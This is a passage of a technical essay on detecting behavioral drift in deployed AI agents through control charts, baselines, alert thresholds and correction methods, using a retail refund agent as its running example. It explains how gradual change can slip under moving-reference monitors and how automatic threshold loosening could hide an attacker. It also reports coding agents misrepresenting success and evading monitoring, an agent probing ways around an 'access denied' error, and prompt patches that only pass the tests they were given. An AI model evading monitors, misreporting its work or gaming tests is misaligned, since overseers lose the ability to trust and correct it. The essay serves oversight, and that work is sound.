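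To monitor the group, Helm and colleagues converted the agents' answers into embeddings, measured how far the group's answers at each step differed from those at every other step, and reduced the result to one number per step. They then drew limits at

μ̂ₜ ± *k*σ̂ₜ,

where μ̂ₜ and σ̂ₜ are the average and standard deviation of that number over a reference window. The fixed window covered steps 100 to 300. The moving window always covered the latest 200 steps.

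As the agents learned, the number drifted below the fixed limits and caused repeated alerts, although nothing was wrong. It stayed mostly within the moving limits. Helm and colleagues conclude that a group of agents that learns from a changing environment needs moving limits.

In the next experiment, one of the five agents became unreliable. From step 400 it gave the others false answers, rarely at first and eventually 75% of the time. When this change took 10 steps, the moving chart signaled it clearly. When it took 800 steps, the chart's limits moved along with the group's behavior, and the monitored number stayed mostly inside them. The slow change also did more lasting harm. The other agents' accuracy dropped sharply after the fast change but partly recovered, whereas after the slow one it declined steadily and settled at a lower level.

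To estimate how often alerts occur, Helm and colleagues ran 100 replications of each of three conditions: no unreliable agent, a change over 100 steps, and a change over 800 steps. They used limits at 2, 3 and 5 standard deviations. The fast change produced a clear burst of alerts at all three limits. The slow change produced fewer alerts, and at 5 standard deviations it was nearly indistinguishable from no change.

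Helm and colleagues used a simple program in these replications instead of a language model, because several hundred runs with a real model would have cost too much. The program looked up stored answers and repeated a false one 80% of the time, about the rate they had seen from the model. Runs with the program and the model looked similar. The replications are therefore good evidence about how information spreads and how the charts respond, but they can't show how a real model's variability would affect the alert rate. The replications also tested only the moving chart, so there is no comparable figure for how quickly fixed limits would have detected the slow change.

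In some larger simulations, with up to 100,000 agents and the same kind of program, false answers reached more than half of the other agents without any rise in alerts. In others, alerts became 1.4 to 1.8 times as common, which an operator might notice. The method would also need changes before live use, because the number for each step depends partly on later steps.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

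Helm and colleagues prove a lemma about moving references. Suppose the measurements are independent, and their average shifts by δ and stays there, with no other change. The average gap between new measurements and the reference starts at δ and shrinks as the window fills with measurements from after the shift, reaching δ/2 halfway through. Once a full window has passed, every value in the reference comes from after the shift, and the chance of an alert is exactly the false-alarm rate again. If the refund agent's rate dropped suddenly from 10% to 8%, a monitor with a 14-day reference would have two weeks to detect it.

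Helm and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently gradual change can shift the group's behavior by a set amount, up to a ceiling, while the chance of an alert at each step stays as close as desired to the false-alarm rate. This result applies to Shewhart charts with moving references and depends on assumptions about how strongly an unreliable agent affects the measurement. They acknowledge that they did not derive these assumptions from the simulation and that the simulated measurements were not independent.

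A further theorem combines the two sides into a "learning–security tradeoff", in which moving limits tolerate legitimate learning but can miss slow harmful change, while fixed limits detect the harmful change but raise false alarms about learning. The proof establishes both failures, but it doesn't show that, in general, moving limits tolerate learning or fixed limits detect harmful change. For example, the lemma implies that a sudden legitimate change would set off a moving chart until the window had absorbed it.

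Helm and colleagues argue, without proving a separate theorem, that a CUSUM with a moving reference retains only the evidence it collected while the window was filling, because the reference absorbs a lasting shift whatever statistic is built on it. The refund example fits this argument, since the CUSUM detected a fall of 0.1 points a day but would accumulate little evidence from a much slower one.

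Their claim that no monitoring method can escape the tradeoff is a conjecture. It is true of a monitor that tracks only one number, if legitimate and harmful change can move that number in the same way, but operators often have more information. In the simulation, 40 of the 50 questions had permanent answers, and no legitimate learning could make a correct answer to one of them wrong. An operator could have set fixed accuracy limits for those questions without penalizing agents for keeping up with the changing ones. This narrows the tradeoff but doesn't disprove the conjecture, because an unreliable agent could still have confined its false answers to the changing questions.

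### Two references and a dated approval

The same division works for the refund agent. Nothing customers do should make it skip an order lookup, so the reference for its compliance with R2 can stay fixed permanently. Its escalation rate can change for good reasons, so there the retailer needs a compromise: a fixed reference for the approved limits, a moving one for sudden faults, and a dated re-approval whenever people decide that a lasting change is legitimate.

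The fixed reference contributes most to detecting slow drift. At the trial's mix of cases, the ranges in R4 allow an overall escalation rate between 7.4% and 12.6%. A fall of 0.1 percentage points a day would break the lower limit on day 26, so the CUSUM alert around day 14 would give the retailer about 12 days to investigate before the agent left its approved range. A statistically clear fall to 9.5% may need no correction, because it is within the range R4 allows.

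The moving reference detects a change sooner when the fixed one is out of date, as in the Christmas example. If it raises no alarm, the retailer has evidence only about the past two weeks. These figures are for a single measure, and an operator that runs both references on dozens of measures will get many more false alarms.

Re-approval needs a date because evidence about an agent goes stale. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, followed a real agent that conducts job interviews by voice and video. Between March and August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 of its interviews in 14 batches. Zhang and Esposito model its reliability as a quantity that moves unpredictably, with a variance of *q* per week that the company's own records don't explain. If *P*₀ is the variance of the estimate just after an evaluation, and *D* is the size of a change that matters, the evaluation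 stops being informative after

*s* = (*D*² − *P*₀)/*q* weeks.

They estimate *s* at about five weeks, taking *D* as the largest change they observed around a software release. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on a few step-like changes. Some of those steps came between logged releases, so real drift may look more like several small jumps than like the refund agent's steady slope. A fixed-reference CUSUM would add up small jumps as well as it would a steady slope.

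The interview agent also improved, with its reliability score rising by 0.53 standard deviations over the period. A monitor with a fixed reference from March would eventually have raised an alert, and someone would have had to decide that the change was welcome and approve a new reference. That decision would have depended on the reviewers. A stricter reviewer joined in May and scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the existing one, which almost completely hid the improvement in the raw averages. Zhang and Esposito could recover it only because both reviewers had scored interviews from the same batches.

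The compromise therefore leaves the hardest part of the tradeoff to people. The charts can establish that escalations have fallen and roughly when the fall began, but a person has to decide whether the fall is legitimate. Xie likewise lists human review among the responses to an alert.

Re-approvals can drift, just as successive rulings on R5 can. If the retailer accepts a fall of half a point every quarter, the approved rate will go from 10% to 6% in two years. Reviewers should therefore compare each proposed reference with the original trial as well as the last approval, and R4's outer limits should stay fixed unless the specification's owner changes them separately.

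## False alarms and the cost of reviewing them

Suppose the retailer now runs 200 agents and charts 20 independent measures for each, such as escalation rate, lookups per conversation and reply length. A single Shewhart chart with three-sigma limits gives a false alarm about once in 370 days, so the retailer's 4,000 charts together give about 11 false alarms a day.

Suppose also that two of the 200 agents have drifted, and that the charts flag each of them on 90% of days. A healthy agent gets a false alarm from at least one of its 20 charts on 5.3% of days. On an average day, the charts therefore flag 1.8 drifted agents and 10.4 healthy ones, so only about 15% of the flagged agents have drifted.

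### Why rare drift makes most alerts false

Let *p* be the share of agents that have drifted, *d* the chance that the charts flag a drifted agent on a given day, and *f* the chance that they flag a healthy one. Bayes' theorem gives

P(drifted | flagged) = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If 1% of agents have drifted (*p* = 0.01) and the monitor flags 90% of those (*d* = 0.9) and 5.3% of healthy agents (*f* = 0.053), about 15% of flagged agents have drifted. Flagging every drifted agent (*d* = 1) would raise that share only to 16%, while halving *f* would raise it to 26%. False alarms affect the share more than missed cases do because healthy agents outnumber drifted ones by 99 to 1.

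People tend to overlook this effect, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies the idea to software that detects break-ins on computer networks. In its example, a small office produces a million log records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion record and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, about 2% are real, and Axelsson expected that "no-one will bother to care when the alarm goes off". He did not measure how many false alarms people tolerate, but he mentioned security lore that the time to defeat an ordinary alarm system is during the day, when the staff are used to false alarms.

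Published test results also depend on the base rate. In SkillGuard's live test, 86% of the skills it flagged had drifted, but 45% of all the skills tested had drifted. If only 1% had drifted and the error rates were the same, about 7% of the flagged skills would have drifted.

This problem is milder for some kinds of misbehavior because they are more common. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organization Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions. Agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in a similar share. Each rate is about 1,000 times the share of intrusion records in Axelsson's example. But if a judge model caught 90% of such sessions and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, only 27% of the sessions it flagged would be bad. These rates also don't measure drift, since an agent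 that misreports 2% of its work every month hasn't changed.

For the retailer, 15% is too optimistic as a long-run figure, because the false alarms continue after it has found and corrected the two drifted agents. If two more agents drift each month, the charts will flag healthy agents about 315 times for every two real discoveries, so fewer than 1% of reviews will find drift.

A drifted agent produces new evidence every day until someone corrects it, whereas an intruder may leave ten records and disappear. The retailer can therefore wait for more evidence of drift before it calls anyone. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) proposes waiting policies even for intrusions, because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

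### Alerts caused by chance

Unwanted alerts can come from chance, from real but harmless changes, or from real improvements. More data reduces only the alerts caused by chance. If gift returns have raised the escalation rate, for example, a larger sample makes an alert more likely.

The simplest way to reduce false alarms caused by chance is to correct for the number of tests. To get one false alarm a week from 4,000 daily charts, the retailer can set each chart's false alarm probability to one in 28,000 per day, which means limits at 4.13 standard deviations. It could also wait for two bad days in a row or use a CUSUM, which adds up evidence over many days. The table compares these rules for a sudden, lasting shift in one measure, assuming independent, normally distributed measurements. Each CUSUM has an allowance of 0.5 and detects shifts in one direction only.

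| Alert rule | False alarms from 4,000 charts | Average wait after a shift of 2σ | Average wait after a shift of 4σ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One day outside 3σ | 11 a day | 6 days | 1 day |
| One day outside 4.13σ | 1 a week | 60 days | 2 days |
| Two days in a row outside the same 3σ limit | 1 in 10 weeks | 46 days | 3 days |
| CUSUM with a threshold of 8.4 | 1 a week | 6 days | 3 days |

Wider limits and the two-day rule delay detection only slightly when the shift is large. For a shift of 2σ, about the size of the refund agent's fall from 10% to 8%, they lengthen the wait from six days to several weeks. The CUSUM detects the 2σ shift as quickly as the original charts did, with about one seventy-fifth of the false alarms, and takes only a day or two longer to detect the larger one.

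### Alerts caused by harmless changes

A holiday or a new product can change what customers ask for, which changes the agent's overall rates. Comparing rates within each type of case prevents many of the resulting alerts, but each type has fewer cases. Suppose the retailer splits the refund agent's 1,000 daily conversations into ten equal types, each with an escalation rate of 10%. Each type then has about 10 escalations a day with a standard deviation of 3, so its chart signals a fall only on days with no escalations. Even if the agent halved its escalations for that type, fewer than 1% of days would have none. Weekly counts would almost always show the change, but the retailer would have to wait for the week to end. Splitting every measure this way would also produce ten times as many charts, and ten times as many false alarms unless the retailer raised the thresholds.

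Grouping alerts by cause helps when one event affects many agents. If a provider updates the model behind 150 agents and all their replies get shorter, the retailer needs one investigation, not 150. Grouping also helps within a single agent, because its measures are rarely independent. An agent that escalates fewer cases will probably issue more refunds, and both charts may signal on the same day. But grouping can hide an agent that started to drift that week for some other reason. The retailer can reduce this risk by removing from the group any agent whose change is much larger than the others' or goes in the opposite direction.

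When the retailer expects a change, such as a product launch, it can announce a period in which it holds back certain alerts. This can delay the detection of unrelated drift. If the refund agent's escalation rate starts falling by 0.1 percentage points a day at the beginning of a three-week period, the CUSUM from the earlier example crosses its threshold on day 14, but the retailer isn't notified until day 21. If the retailer switches the chart off for the period and restarts it from zero, the alert comes on day 24, when the rate is 7.6%. The retailer should keep the chart running and hold back only the notification. It should announce in advance which measures the period covers and when it ends, and it should never hold back alerts about hard rules.

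### Alerts caused by improvements

The refund agent sometimes skipped order lookups during its trial. If it stops skipping them, none of the remedies above suits the change, because the change is real and lasting and may affect every type of case.

For some measures, the retailer can set a limit in one direction only. Violations of R2, for example, need an alert only when they become more common. But a violation rate that suddenly drops to zero can also mean that the checking program has stopped working, so the retailer should periodically test the program with a trace known to break the rule. Escalations need limits in both directions, since a fall could mean that service has improved or that customers can't reach a person. Someone has to review a fall once, and if it is a real improvement, the retailer can approve a new reference so that the same alert doesn't return every day.

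### Error budgets

*The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018), a guide by Google engineers to running large online services, judges an alert rule by four properties. Precision is the share of alerts that correspond to a significant event, and recall is the share of significant events that cause an alert. Detection time is how long the alert takes to arrive, and reset time is how long it continues after someone fixes the problem. In the example with 200 agents, the three-sigma charts have a precision of 15% and a recall of 90% on a given day. Reset time matters for a CUSUM, which can stay above its threshold for weeks after a repair unless someone resets it to zero.

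Google's engineers mostly tie their alerts to an error budget, the amount of failure a service is allowed in a given period. This works well for a soft rule such as R3, which covers what the agent tells customers about their refunds. If the agent issues 600 refunds a day and the retailer wants 99% of them to comply, the budget for 30 days is 180 lapses, or 1% of 18,000 refunds. The *Workbook* suggests an urgent alert when a service uses 2% of its monthly budget in an hour, and a routine ticket when it uses 10% in three days. For R3, that means about four lapses in an hour or 18 in three days.

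A budget prevents alerts about changes that are statistically clear but too small to matter, though it also leaves some drift unreported. For example, lapses can quadruple from 0.2% to 0.8% of refunds without the agent ever using up its budget. An operator that wants early warning also needs a drift chart, whose alerts can go to a weekly review instead of interrupting someone.

Every violation of R1 should cause an alert, because a hard rule has no budget for failures. The refund agent issues about 1,200 refunds above $100 in 30 days, so a 99% target would permit 12 of them without staff approval. Google's engineers argue that 100% is the wrong target for almost any service, since users barely notice the last fraction of a percent and it is expensive to achieve. Their argument applies to small, interchangeable failures, unlike an unapproved $5,000 refund. Alerts for R1 don't come from chance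 variation in a rate, so a false one points to a fault in the rule, the records or the checker, which the retailer can fix. Bhardwaj's contracts attach a probability to hard rules, but the retailer can use it as an estimate of the agent's reliability without permitting any violations.

### What operators report

Experts who monitor AI systems have not agreed on where to set thresholds. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring in 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines what the participants said with a review of 87 papers. Participants wanted baselines and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. The obstacles they named included drift detection, the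 cost of human reviewers and tracking performance over long periods. One participant said it was unclear what the plan was after a monitor found an anomaly.

Rao and colleagues also list as an obstacle that labels establishing whether an output was correct are often late, expensive or unavailable. Without them, an operator can't tell how many of its alerts were false, let alone how many cases it missed. The report draws on opinions and literature, so it shows which problems practitioners worry about but not how often monitors go wrong.

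Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data for each agent and then routing anomalies by type. Slow responses and errors go to an automated investigation, changes in behavior go to a person, and security problems go straight to an urgent queue. AWS warns that treating every anomaly as equally urgent causes alert fatigue, in which teams start to ignore real problems. Routing keeps the retailer's 11 false alarms a day out of the urgent queue, but they all concern behavior, so they still go to human review, the most expensive of the three routes.

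AWS also warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous. It recommends updating the baseline on a rolling basis, weekly for agents under active development and monthly or less often for stable ones. These updates reduce alerts about legitimate change, but they can also make "a slowly rising escalation rate" part of the baseline, which hides a problem the guidance is meant to catch.

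In a survey by Abnormal AI, 46% of security professionals said they could not establish safe baselines for agents (Geller, 2026, *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents*). About two in five respondents to the same survey rated their organizations very or extremely effective at it (Pogorelec, 2026, *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*). That leaves surprisingly few in the middle, and respondents may have had different kinds of baseline in mind. A baseline of which systems an agent logs into is much easier to establish than one of how it treats customers. The answers are also self-assessments, and Abnormal AI sells behavioral monitoring, so it benefits commercially if companies worry about this problem.

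The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) describes a review of about 16.9 million security alerts from many companies. AI tools and agents set off about 73,000 of them, and the monthly number rose by 685% between February and June 2026. Of these 73,000 alerts, 94.1% were noise, such as a developer's coding agent reading stored passwords as part of its work. Another 5.8% were real risks, such as an agent running with its permission safeguards switched off, and 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, were attacks. The detectors were looking for intrusions, not drift, but the high share of noise shows how unreliable alerts can be when normal agent activity resembles what the detectors look for.

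OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents produced far fewer alerts. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) summarizes an account the company published in March. Over five months, a judge model reviewed tens of millions of agent sessions, usually within 30 minutes after they ended. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and no real conversation reached the highest level. The moderate alerts averaged about seven a day, or fewer than one per 10,000 sessions. In one case, an agent tried several ways around an "access denied" error, and OpenAI changed a prompt that had encouraged this.

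A low alert rate does not show that the alerts were accurate. Many of the 1,000 alerts came from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the system, and Tarre gives no figure for how many of the others reviewers dismissed. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but employees probably notice only some of the problems, and OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how many the monitor misses. The monitor judges each session on its own, so these figures provide little information about slow changes across sessions.

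No operator seems to have published a false-alarm rate for drift detection on deployed agents. The retailer would have to measure its own.

### Choosing a threshold from costs

Let *c* be the cost of a false alarm, including the reviewer's time and any interruption to the agent's work. Let *n* be the number of agents that start to drift each month, and *L* the cost of leaving one undetected for a day. For a CUSUM with threshold *h*, let *F*(*h*) be the number of false alarms a month and *D*(*h*) the average delay in days. The monthly cost that depends on the threshold is

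*cF*(*h*) + *nLD*(*h*).

Suppose a false alarm costs $200, which is plausible because, as Pogorelec notes, investigating unusual activity can take hours. Suppose also that two agents a month drift by 2σ on one measure. The table shows the cost for the retailer's 4,000 charts if undetected drift costs $100 or $10,000 a day.

| Threshold | False alarms a month | Average delay | Monthly cost, *L* = $100 | Monthly cost, *L* = $10,000 |
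| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 128 | 3.9 days | $26,400 | $103,000 |
| 7 | 17 | 5.2 days | $4,500 | $108,000 |
| 9 | 2.3 | 6.6 days | $1,800 | $132,000 |
| 11 | 0.3 | 7.9 days | $1,600 | $158,000 |

When drift does little harm, the retailer should choose a threshold of about 10 or 11 and accept the longer delay in detecting it. When drift does more harm, a threshold between 5 and 7 is better, even though the lower end of that range produces several false alarms a day. The retailer should therefore set a separate threshold for each measure. For example, refunds to the wrong person should have a lower threshold than the length of greetings, because a rise in those refunds needs to be caught sooner.

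The calculation assumes that reviewers treat the 128th false alarm of the month as carefully as the first. If frequent false alarms lead them to dismiss half of the real alarms, and the chart restarts after each dismissal, the average delay at a threshold of 5 doubles to 7.8 days. With *L* = $10,000, the monthly cost rises to about $181,000, and a threshold of 7 becomes clearly better. Alert fatigue is therefore a reason to set thresholds higher than the cost of reviewers' time alone would justify.

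Cheaper reviews allow a lower threshold. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before any human response: probes of the model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigating agent and an automated investigation. Suppose the retailer adds one automated check that costs $2 per alert and dismisses 90% of false alarms. At a threshold of 5, 13 false alarms a month would reach a person, and the total monthly cost of false alarms would fall from about $25,600 to $2,800. The check would also dismiss some alerts caused by real drift, especially if it runs on the same model as the agent.

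All these estimates depend on knowing which alerts were false. Erbacher (2022) argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that false positives deserve the same depth of analysis as true positives. The retailer can start by recording why a reviewer dismissed each alert: chance, a harmless change, an improvement or a disputed reading of a rule. After a few months, it will know its precision and which remedy it needs most. To estimate recall, it also has to review a random sample of agents that no chart has flagged. If 1% of those agents have drifted, a sample of 20 has only an 18% chance of including one, so this estimate will take much longer.

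## Responding to an alert: correct the agent or revise the baseline

Suppose the refund agent's escalation rate has been falling by 0.1 percentage points a day, and its chart signals an alert on day 14, when the rate is 8.6%. The retailer can first confirm the measurement, then find the cause, then limit the agent's authority if the risk warrants it, and finally either restore the agent or approve the change. But if the agent breaks a hard rule, for example by issuing a $5,000 refund without approval, the retailer should take away its refund tool before investigating.

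### From the alert to a decision

Broken logging, a changed judge model or a new mix of cases can all produce an alert, so the retailer should rule these out first. It should then check new data, because the rates on days that trigger an alert tend to be low partly by chance. If the true rate were still 10%, the measured rate over the next two days' 2,000 conversations would fall below 8.9% only about 5% of the time. If the true rate were 8.6%, that would happen about two times in three. A two-day check can therefore confirm the drift, but a normal result isn't enough to dismiss the alert.

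To find the cause, the retailer can replay opening requests from the trial on a copy of the agent that can't move money, changing one part at a time. If the copy escalates 10% of them with the notes the agent had at approval but 8.6% with its current notes, memory is the likely cause. If it escalates 10% with everything set as it is now, the customers or the tools' results have probably changed. The retailer needs several thousand replays to establish a difference this small.

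How urgently the retailer needs to act depends on how soon the agent will leave its approved range. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) estimates this time by dividing the current safety margin by the speed at which it is shrinking. For the refund agent, this gives about 12 days. The retailer should calculate this separately for each measure. In the paper's worked example, an average of three margins would have lasted another 1,219 operations, but the only shrinking margin would have run out after 181.

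If the investigation will take longer than that, the retailer can restrict the agent in the meantime. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes three settings to reduce when conditions get worse: how independently the agent may act, which tools it may use, and how long it may work before a checkpoint. For the refund agent, the retailer could require staff approval above $25 instead of $100, remove the refund tool, or require a review after every 50 conversations. The paper is a proposal without experiments and leaves open how an agent's guarantees should weaken as it drifts.

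Restrictions also affect the measurement. If staff must approve every refund, escalations rise regardless of the agent's own tendency to escalate. The retailer then has to measure that tendency on a copy of the agent with the original permissions.

### Matching the action to the cause

| Cause | Action | Can the retailer reverse the action? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edited prompt or setting | Restore the approved version | Yes, if it keeps the replaced one |
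| New model version | Return to the approved version and pin it, so that requests always use it | Yes, while the provider offers both |
| Instruction lost in compaction | Reload the instruction word for word | Yes |
| Misleading notes in memory | Hide the notes from the agent, then delete them | Hiding, yes; deletion, only with a backup |
| Tool result with a new meaning | Correct the tool or the agent's instructions for it | Yes |
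| Fault at the provider | Send cases to staff or to a tested backup model | Yes |
| Different customers | Often none, apart from reviewing the baseline | Yes, by withdrawing the approval |
| Unknown cause, serious harm | Pause the agent | Yes, but customers have to wait |

It makes sense to try reversible actions first. The retailer can hide suspicious notes for a week and see whether escalations recover before it deletes anything. However, reversing an action does not undo its effects, including any refunds the agent sent or changes it made to its memory while the action was in force.

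For the same reason, restoring the configuration may not restore the behavior. Suppose a colleague adds a line encouraging store credit to the prompt, and over three weeks the agent writes 400 notes about customers who accepted it. When the retailer removes the line, every declared setting matches the baseline again, but the notes still bias the agent toward store credit. An approved prompt may also work differently with a newer model, and the provider may have retired the version the retailer tested it with.

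The retailer should therefore judge a repair by the agent's behavior. One week of data measures the escalation rate precisely enough to distinguish a return to 10% from a rate still at 8.6%.

### A model of drift and recovery

Bhardwaj models an agent under a behavioral contract as a contest between drift and correction:

d*D* = (α − γ*D*)d*t* + σd*W*.

In a short time d*t*, drift adds αd*t* to the drift score *D*, correction removes γ*D*d*t*, and σd*W* adds random noise. Correction grows stronger as the score rises, so the score settles around a long-run average of α/γ.

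If the drift rate α is 0.02 a day and the correction rate γ is 0.1 a day, the score settles around 0.2. Starting from zero, it reaches 0.1 in about seven days. Doubling γ halves the long-run average to 0.1. Without correction, the score would reach 0.2 after ten days and keep rising. With γ at 0.1 and the noise level σ at 0.02, the long-run standard deviation, σ/√(2γ), is about 0.045, so the score would be above 0.27 roughly 5% of the time.

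An operator needs the long-run average drift score, α/γ, to be well below the level at which drift does harm. Bhardwaj emphasizes the condition γ > α, which only keeps that average below 1. Since the score can't exceed 1 by definition, this condition alone guarantees almost nothing. The model also assumes that correction pulls the score toward zero in proportion to the score's size. Experiments are needed to establish whether a reworded prompt or a reminder does this.

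The same assumption underlies Bhardwaj's example of an agent that has a 99% chance of complying at each of 100 steps. The agent has a 37% chance of completing all 100 steps without a lapse. With recovery, the example offers a different guarantee, a lower bound of 95% on the chance that the agent recovers in time from any lapses. Even then, 63% of sessions still contain a lapse.

The bound also depends heavily on the recovery rate. If *r* is the share of lapses from which the agent recovers, the bound for this agent is 1 − 100 × 0.01 × (1 − *r*), which equals *r*. At a recovery rate of 17%, the lowest that Bhardwaj measured in long sessions, the bound is only 17%, below the agent's 37% chance of having no lapse at all. If lapses and recoveries are independent, the exact figure is 43%.

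### What the contract experiments found

In four experiments, Bhardwaj ran 1,980 sessions in which models gave financial advice. The first experiment used seven models in 420 sessions, and the other three used four of those models. In sessions with a contract, the prompt listed the rules, and when a judge model found that the agent had broken a soft rule, the software asked the agent to try again, at most once per turn. Agents without a contract got neither the rules nor the retry.

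The recovery rates of 17% to 100% come from 12-turn sessions with four models:

| Model | Recovery rate | Broken soft rules per session | Average drift score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 15.7 | 0.109 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18.6 | 0.180 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 9.8 | 0.069 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 17% | 19.3 | 0.198 |

A higher recovery rate did not mean better behavior overall. Llama recovered half as often as GPT-5.2 or Claude but broke the fewest soft rules and had the lowest drift score.

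In another experiment, which removed parts of the contract, switching off recovery left the average drift score and the number of broken soft rules identical to every reported digit for all four models. This is surprising because Bhardwaj describes the sessions as independent, and it provides no evidence that recovery reduced drift. An overall reliability index fell by about 0.21, but the index includes recovery success, so switching off recovery would lower it even if nothing else changed.

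The shape of the drift doesn't clearly support the equation either. GPT-5.2's score stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then climbed to 0.169 by the twelfth. Under the equation, a score that starts below its long-run average rises fastest at first and then levels off. The experiment has no drift scores for agents without contracts, so it can't show that contracts reduced drift.

In the first experiment, agents with contracts broke about 6.2 soft rules per session, compared with about 0.1 for agents without them. Taken at face value, these results mean that the agents with contracts behaved worse on these rules. Bhardwaj argues that contracts reveal violations that would otherwise go unseen, but the paper states that the same evaluator checked the sessions without contracts afterward, which should have revealed their violations too.

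Outside the experiments, the software's default response to a broken soft rule is only a notification. The operator has to supply the correction.

### Patching a prompt and steering a run

Chaitanya and Gundakaram (2026) describe PRISM, a system for customer-service agents on the platform of their employer, Yellow.ai. PRISM turns written requirements into test conversations, an average of 52 per agent, with prepared tool replies, and reruns them every day. When a previously passing test fails, a language model diagnoses the agent's prompt and rewrites the parts it identifies as the cause, and PRISM repeats the tests until they pass. An operator reviews the patch before deploying it.

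PRISM tested 35 agents daily for three weeks, for a total of 735 runs, with GPT-4.1 acting as both the agent and the judge. Seven of the runs, across four agents, found failures, and PRISM repaired all seven within 24 hours. Chaitanya and Gundakaram report this as 99% production reliability, but the figure is the share of daily test runs without a failure and does not measure how well real conversations went.

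It is also unclear how many of the seven failed runs were due to drift. The 735 runs contained about 38,000 test conversations, so if each conversation had a one-in-5,500 chance of failing at random, about seven runs would fail. Chaitanya and Gundakaram count sampling variation among the causes of drift, but a test that fails by chance may pass the next day without any repair. Repeating each failed test several times with the old prompt would distinguish chance failures from drift.

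PRISM also looks for the fault in the prompt even when it lies elsewhere. If misleading notes have made the refund agent escalate less, a stronger instruction to escalate may offset their effect, but the notes remain. When someone later deletes them and the stronger instruction is still in place, the agent may escalate too much.

LivePlan, Liu and colleagues' monitor for coding agents, corrects a run in progress. When its rules detect a problem, a stronger language model suggests the next step. LivePlan can block a harmful action up to five times in a row before letting the agent proceed, and it waits at least five steps between calls to the stronger model.

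Liu and colleagues tested LivePlan with three agent models on two sets of real software issues. It raised the share of issues solved by 5.0 to 15.2 percentage points. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 13.2% to 28.4% on the harder set, and MiniMax-M2.5 from 52.5% to 58.0%. To allow for luck, they also measured the gains on just those issues in the harder set where two uncorrected runs had given the same result. These gains were smaller, at 3.4 to 9.9 points. Some of the improvement probably comes from the stronger model's knowledge.

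Correction can also break work that was going well. The table shows how many issues from the harder set each agent solved without correction but failed with it.

| Method | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New plan after a complete first run | 26 | 12 | 22 |
| Advice every five steps | 16 | 11 | 17 |
| Standard messages when a rule detects a problem | 16 | 13 | 15 |
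| LivePlan | 2 | 2 | 7 |

In one case, a new plan sent the agent looking for a file that didn't exist. Regular advice did harm when the advising model misjudged the situation, for instance by telling an agent to keep searching for a bug it had just found. LivePlan's few losses mostly occurred because the agent failed to carry out correct advice. For example, one agent made a correct edit and later reversed it.

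These results support correction better than the contract experiments do, because they compare finished work with and without it. But LivePlan compares a run with a general idea of good workflow rather than an approved baseline. It can stop an agent from skipping a test today without showing whether the agent skips tests more often than it did in March. PRISM compares behavior over time, but its evidence that repairs work is weaker.

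### Overcorrection and patches that only pass the test

In Bhardwaj's equation, stronger correction is always better, since a larger γ lowers both the average score and its variation. This stops being true when corrections are made in separate steps or are based on old data. Suppose the refund agent has escalated 8% of cases for some time, and an edit brings the rate back to 10%. A week later, a dashboard that averages the last 14 days shows 9%. If staff make another edit to raise the rate by one point, the true rate becomes 11%. They should wait until the average covers only conversations after the first edit.

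Adjusting the agent in response to noise is also harmful. If staff adjusted the agent every day to cancel the previous day's full deviation from 10%, the standard deviation of the daily rate would rise from 0.95 to about 1.34 percentage points, even though the agent had not drifted.

Chaitanya and Gundakaram saw a similar problem when they let a model rewrite the whole prompt after each failure. The rewrites often fixed the failing tests but broke others, so the process went back and forth. Changing only the parts linked to the failures led to steady improvement in most cases.

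A small patch can still get the agent to pass a test without fixing the behavior. If the agent fails a probe about a $140 blender, a repair model might add a rule about blenders. The agent will then pass that probe but keep refunding $140 toasters without approval. PRISM's repair model is given the transcripts of the failed tests and works until the agent passes those same tests. Chaitanya and Gundakaram report no results on tests the repair model had not been given. The retailer can keep half its probes hidden from the repair process and accept a patch only if the agent passes the hidden probes too. It should replace a hidden probe once the result has influenced a repair.

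### Who may loosen a limit

Marín and Chaudhary object to recovery that relaxes thresholds automatically. In RiskGate, their proposed system, automatic interventions may tighten a limit or stop the agent, but only people may loosen a limit. Suppose the limit on a drift measure is 0.085 and the agent has reached 0.080. RiskGate expresses the remaining margin as a share of the limit, here about 6%. If software responded by raising the limit to 0.16, the margin would rise to 50% without any change in the agent's behavior. An attacker who could trigger such changes could hide almost anything, and slow drift could be hidden the same way without an attacker.

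They aim this objection at Bhardwaj's contracts, where they take recovery to mean relaxing a threshold after a violation. The contracts don't define recovery that way. Their corrective actions range from changing the prompt to reducing autonomy, handing over to a person or ending the session. None of these relaxes a threshold, and in the experiments recovery was only a request to try again.

The objection does apply to one of Bhardwaj's ideas for future work, letting contracts adjust *p*, δ and *k* in response to past compliance. If an agent started breaking more soft rules, such a contract could raise δ, the share it tolerates, and the agent would appear compliant again.

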